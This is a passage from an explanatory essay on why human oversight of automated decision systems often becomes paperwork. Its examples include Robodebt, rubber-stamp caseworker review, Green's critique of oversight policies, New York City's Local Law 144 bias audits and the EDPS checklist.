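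Stopping the scheme after Carney's ruling could have prevented much of the harm. Figures in the Australian Government's *Government Response* imply that about 929,000 of the scheme's 1.15 million reviews belonged to programmes that started in early 2017 or later.

The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch had not read the ruling. She said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, or fewer than one a week. Her staff had other work, but they didn't need to read every decision. Sorting the decisions by the method in dispute would have shown that the tribunal had doubted averaging in nearly four in five of the decisions about it.

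The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. The table pairs some of them with the failures they address.

| Where the feedback broke | What the Commission recommended |
|---|---|
| Frontline staff lacked good channels for their concerns | Better channels, with managers who review and respond to the feedback |
| First-level tribunal decisions stayed unpublished | Publishing those with significant legal or policy implications |
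| The head of the department did not hear about the adverse decisions | A system that brings significant decisions to that person |
| The Administrative Review Council, which could have monitored the decisions, had lost its funding | Restoring the council or a similar body |
| An official misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government | A legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman's investigations |

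Deliberate deception played a part. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced that two of six people the inquiry had referred to the commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. A statement by independent member of parliament Kate Chaney, *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), identifies one of them as a former deputy secretary who misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Better reporting forms would not have stopped her, but published decisions would have made the deception harder to sustain, because outsiders could have checked the department's claims.

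Kyrou, a judge, described a bill to replace the tribunal. The bill would require the new tribunal's leaders to report systemic problems to ministers and would allow the tribunal to compel an agency to attend a hearing. He believes these and other changes would have brought Robodebt before a senior panel in 2017, but he acknowledges that the department could have avoided the panel's ruling by offering to settle. An agency that settles every strong challenge could still keep using an unlawful method for a long time.

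The government eventually corrected the debts in bulk. *Rewinding Robodebt* (Browne and Brumby-Rendell, 2020) puts the refunds at $721 million for 373,000 people, an average of about $1,900 each. The government also cancelled almost 50,000 debts that nobody had started paying.

### From one error to all similar cases

A confirmed error should start a search for others, whether it was found through an audit, a staff report or an appeal. Suppose a claimant proves that a benefits agency's software has counted her housing grant as wages. The agency corrects her claim and saves the decision record before anyone changes the software. An investigator then looks for the cause. A clerk's typing mistake may affect only her, but an error caused by a software update may affect everyone who has received the same grant since the update.

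In the second case, staff search the decision records for claims that combine this grant with that software version. Suppose they find 2,600, check 100 at random, and find 40 wrong. That suggests about 1,040 wrong claims (plausibly 800 to 1,300). Because the share is so high, the agency should recalculate all 2,600 and pay what it owes without waiting for people to appeal. Until then, it should suspend any debt collection on those claims.

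Different people have to carry out these steps. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between staff who correct single outputs, developers who can redesign or retrain the system, and compliance officers who can require developers to do so. A caseworker who fixes one claim therefore has to report the problem, and someone with more authority has to respond to her.

A deadline would make it harder for an agency to ignore a tribunal's ruling, as Australia's welfare department did. For example, when a tribunal rejects a method, the agency could have 28 days to appeal publicly or stop using the method. Repeated settlements over the same method should trigger the same deadline, or the agency could avoid it by settling cases.

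The EDPS recommends using the lessons in staff training and reconsidering the oversight procedure once developers have repaired the software. The agency can also turn some of the faulty claims, with names and addresses changed, into seeded cases. It needs a fresh sample to check the repair. If 149 new claims involving the housing grant contain no such error, the error rate for these claims has probably fallen from about 40% to below 2%.

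## When oversight rules produce only paperwork

Finding and correcting errors takes staff time, and an organisation can often satisfy an oversight rule without doing either. If the rule requires only that a person review each decision, recording the reviewer's name and the time may be enough.

### How a review becomes a signature

Suppose a new law requires an official to review each recommendation an AI makes to stop someone's benefit. The agency adds a checkbox to its software, and the caseworker ticks it to confirm that she has considered all the evidence. The software records her name and the time.

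The caseworker's target stays at 90 cases a day. She has 360 usable minutes, or four per case, but a proper review takes 12. Ticking the box 90 times, at five seconds each, takes her seven and a half minutes a day. Reviewing all 90 cases properly would take three caseworkers.

An auditor samples 200 decisions at the end of the year, finds a name and a time on 198 of them, and reports 99% compliance. He did not recheck any cases, so he would have reported the same figure whether the caseworkers had caught every wrong recommendation or none.

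Later, a claimant loses her home because of a wrong decision, and her lawyer asks who made it. The agency produces the record, which is now evidence against the caseworker because she confirmed in writing that she had considered everything. The record doesn't show that she had to decide 89 other cases that day. She becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking blame that would otherwise fall on the managers who set her target.

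This can happen without anyone being dishonest. In this example, the agency's lawyers followed the wording of the rule, the auditor checked what the rule required, and the managers kept a target that was older than the law. Spatola calls such review "procedural theater" and argues that time pressure and productivity targets can make it rational for an official to rely on the system. The bulk denials that former Cigna doctors described were a cruder version of such review.

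A committee can be as powerless as a single reviewer. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

### Why auditors and courts accept the record

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often cannot inspect an organisation's work directly, so they check its control systems instead. Organisations then learn to produce records that are easy to audit. An auditor can check thousands of files for a name and a time, but to judge whether a caseworker reviewed one file properly, they have to redo the case.

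The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil-rights laws that banned discrimination but left much unclear about how to comply. Many employers wrote policies and set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges came to treat these structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked, so employers' own practices helped determine what the law required.

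The same could happen with AI oversight. The EU's AI Act will require overseers of high-risk systems to have the "necessary" training. If most hospitals settle on a two-hour course, courts may come to accept that as enough. This extends Edelman's argument to a new field, and she did not think every such structure was empty.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that oversight rules can do harm even when agencies follow them. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, but an agency can get around these restrictions by adding a nominal reviewer. Others either rely on officials' discretion to override the system or require "meaningful" oversight.

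Green first argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. They tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases, and explanations and training don't solve the problem. In several American jurisdictions, for example, judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

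Green's second claim is that the promise of human review makes flawed systems seem safe enough to use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence can't improve sentencing. The court could reply that a score can be one factor among several, but it would then need evidence that judges weigh it sensibly.

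Oversight rules also shift blame towards the people operating the system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but he holds the police leadership and the vendors mainly responsible because they chose to deploy the system.

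Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it. The agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision, that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Researchers would test this in experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners. The agency would publish the results, obtain public approval before launch and continue monitoring afterwards. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would let the algorithm decide mostly by itself. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would have people decide without it.

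A defender of human oversight could reply that reviewers can be useful without being reliable. Green acknowledges that hotline workers in Allegheny County departed from many wrong scores, and the Swedish mammography trial found good results from radiologists working with AI. But the trial compared this whole arrangement with the existing one, which is close to what Green wants agencies to do, so it also supports his proposal.

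Requiring proof in advance can also do harm by delaying a useful tool. If tests and approval take two years, people go on suffering from mistakes that officials make without it. In unclear cases, Green would leave the decision entirely to humans, which is safer only if they already do the job reasonably well.

The most serious difficulty is that the justification could become paperwork too. An agency could commission a short experiment with volunteers who have no daily target, then publish a long report that hardly anyone reads. Spatola also found that people rely more on a system as they use it, which suggests that short experiments will overstate how well people oversee it. Monitoring after launch would help, provided someone outside the agency checks the results.

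### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Employers that use a covered tool to hire or promote people must have it audited every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates they use it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

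The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law.

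Whether the law covers a tool depends on how much influence people have over the decision. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one be covered. An employer can decide that it is exempt because its recruiters give other factors as much weight as the score, and it doesn't have to show anyone that they do.

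In interviews for *Auditing Work* (2024), people who knew how the city had drafted the law said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching for the required documents. After checking and follow-up emails, the researchers had found audits from 18 of 391 employers, notices from 13 and both from 11. These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer without a public audit may have used no covered tool, decided it was exempt or kept its audit private. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

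The search took place only four months after the law took effect, and it covered employers that tend to recruit university graduates. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The audits that employers did publish looked reassuring, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers had a reason to withhold a bad ratio, since it could help someone sue them for discrimination under federal law. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year. If an employer thinks it has a 5% chance of paying that, the expected cost is about $27,000, which may be much less than the cost of a lawsuit.

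In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This need not contradict the earlier result, because one audit contains many ratios. They also found audits from which a job applicant could learn almost nothing. Some used randomly generated scores instead of real applicants' scores, and 83% of the audits were missing the sex or race of some applicants.

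Missing data can greatly change the ratio of selection rates between groups. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women, giving a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the ratio would be 0.6 if the tool rejected them all (45 of 150 women selected) and about 1.27 if it selected them all. Under extreme assumptions like these, Gerchick and colleagues calculate that 70% of the ratios they could test might be below 0.8. The share falls to 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

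*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also notes that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole decision process. A good result for the tool alone doesn't show whether recruiters correct its mistakes or add their own.

The city's enforcement had similar weaknesses. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the responsible city department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same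 audits.

The department's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt also list incomplete documentation among the failings. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and could benefit from stricter enforcement. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including training staff to handle complaints and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools.

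### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS's May 2026 checklist for EU institutions includes several protections that the caseworker in the example lacked, such as a maximum workload per shift and authority to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal. Under the checklist, institutions should also look for the root cause of a failure instead of a scapegoat, plant anomalies in the work where this is safe, and record how quickly and accurately staff respond.

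Under other items, which concern managers, senior leaders should have training in oversight, and the institution should review its oversight procedure whenever it updates the system. The EDPS also warns, much as Green argues, that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the institution should not put it into use until the problem is properly solved.

The checklist is for self-assessment, and the EDPS says that it is "not designed to be used as a formal compliance assessment tool". An institution could tick every box without improving any decisions. It could set the workload limit at 400 cases per shift or plant test errors that nobody could miss. Every root-cause analysis could conclude that the reviewer had failed to follow procedure. Staff might have authority on paper to stop the system but know that the last person who used that authority did not get her contract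 renewed.

The EDPS sets no minimum detection rate or maximum caseload. That is reasonable because some reviews take much longer than others, but it lets each institution set its own standard. A tick on the checklist would be more informative with a figure and its source beside it, such as "30 cases per shift, based on timed reviews averaging 12 minutes". The checklist also recommends independent outside audits, whose auditors could check the figure.

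### Paper evidence and working evidence

Paperwork can show that an organisation has a procedure, but not what happened when people used it. Evidence of what happened is harder to produce, but it can also be misleading.

| Paper evidence | Working evidence | How the working evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A training certificate | The share of known errors that staff catch, and of good advice that they reject, six months later | Staff warn each other about the test cases |
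| A reviewer's name and the time | Blind rechecks of a random sample of accepted recommendations | The second reviewer sees the first decision |
| A workload policy | Cases per reviewer on the busiest days, compared with the time a proper check takes | Managers record only the average day |
| A written right to override | The number of overrides that proved correct, and what happened to staff who made mistaken ones | Staff override only when they are certain |
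| A procedure for stopping the system | The minutes staff need to pause it in an unannounced drill | Managers warn the staff on duty |
| An appeal form | Decisions corrected, including those of people who did not appeal | The agency settles strong cases before anyone rules on them |
| A published bias audit | Selection rates for the employer's own applicants after recruiters have decided | Many applicants' details are missing |

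Paper evidence is still necessary, because nobody can run a drill on stopping the system if no procedure for stopping it exists. But an auditor who has time for only a few checks will usually learn more from a 20-minute unannounced drill than from reading the procedure for 20 minutes.

### How people game oversight targets

Donald Campbell and Charles Goodhart warned decades ago that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it to make decisions. Override rates are an example. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the process is effectively automated. A manager who wants to avoid that conclusion might require staff to override at least 5% of recommendations.

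Suppose a caseworker receives 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. She overrides 30, and 25 of those overrides are correct. To meet the quota, she needs 20 more. If she chooses them at random from the 970 recommendations she accepted, she will on average correct about half an error and overturn more than 19 sound recommendations, making her decisions worse even though her record will look more independent.

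A quota that requires caseworkers to override 5% of recommendations does more harm as the system improves. If only ten of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a caseworker who catches all ten still has to overturn 40 good ones to meet the quota. With a ceiling on overrides, staff may instead accept recommendations they doubt once they get close to the limit.

Rules requiring two signatures are also easy to game. Two reviewers who can each catch 60% of errors will together catch 84% if they work independently, but only 60% if the second countersigns without checking. The file looks the same in both cases. A target for answering escalations within a day may lead managers to close them with the word "noted". An agency can reduce successful appeals by improving its decisions or by making it harder to appeal.

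Auditing a sample of overrides as well as acceptances gives caseworkers less reason to game an override quota, because if a caseworker makes 20 extra overrides just to meet it, most of them will count against her. The deployer should also avoid linking pay to any single measure.

### What weak rules still make possible

Even a weakly enforced rule can produce records that outsiders use. Gerchick and colleagues could find the audits with random scores only because the law had led employers to publish those audits. The law also made a city department responsible for enforcement, which allowed the Comptroller to test how well the department enforced it.

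Courts can use such records too. The contract claims against UnitedHealth rest on the company's own plan documents. Unions can similarly use an employer's written promises about AI, and ProPublica's reporters drew on Cigna's monthly scorecards. Pi and colleagues found that unions and professional groups often challenged AI systems before anyone had suffered direct harm. At that stage there may be no injured person, so a written duty or a missing document may be the best evidence.

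Rules can also change organisations from the inside. One person interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that the New York audits, though highly imperfect, had made clients think about responsible AI. Another said that documentation helped ordinary staff see that they could have a say in how their company used AI. Both worked in the auditing business and had an interest in believing this. A third doubted that a harmed job seeker could ever meet the burden of proof in a complaint.

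Because these records are useful, organisations also have a reason not to create or publish them, and some New York employers seem to have decided not to. Gerchick and colleagues therefore recommend that employers file every audit with the regulator, which would keep them all on one public website. They had to save their own copies of audits because employers and auditors were replacing old ones with new ones at the same web address.

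Weak disclosure rules are easier to defend than weak human review rules. Local Law 144 does not make a discriminatory tool lawful, so even a poor audit adds some information. But a requirement for human review may be the main reason a court or legislature allows an agency to use a system at all. If the review is only a formality, people are exposed to a system that might otherwise not have been used, which is the harm Green describes.

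A review rule can at least require records that are fair to the person who signs. If the agency in the first example had to record each caseworker's daily caseload with her signature, the claimant's lawyer would see that the caseworker had four minutes for a review that takes 12, and could bring the claim against the managers who set the target.
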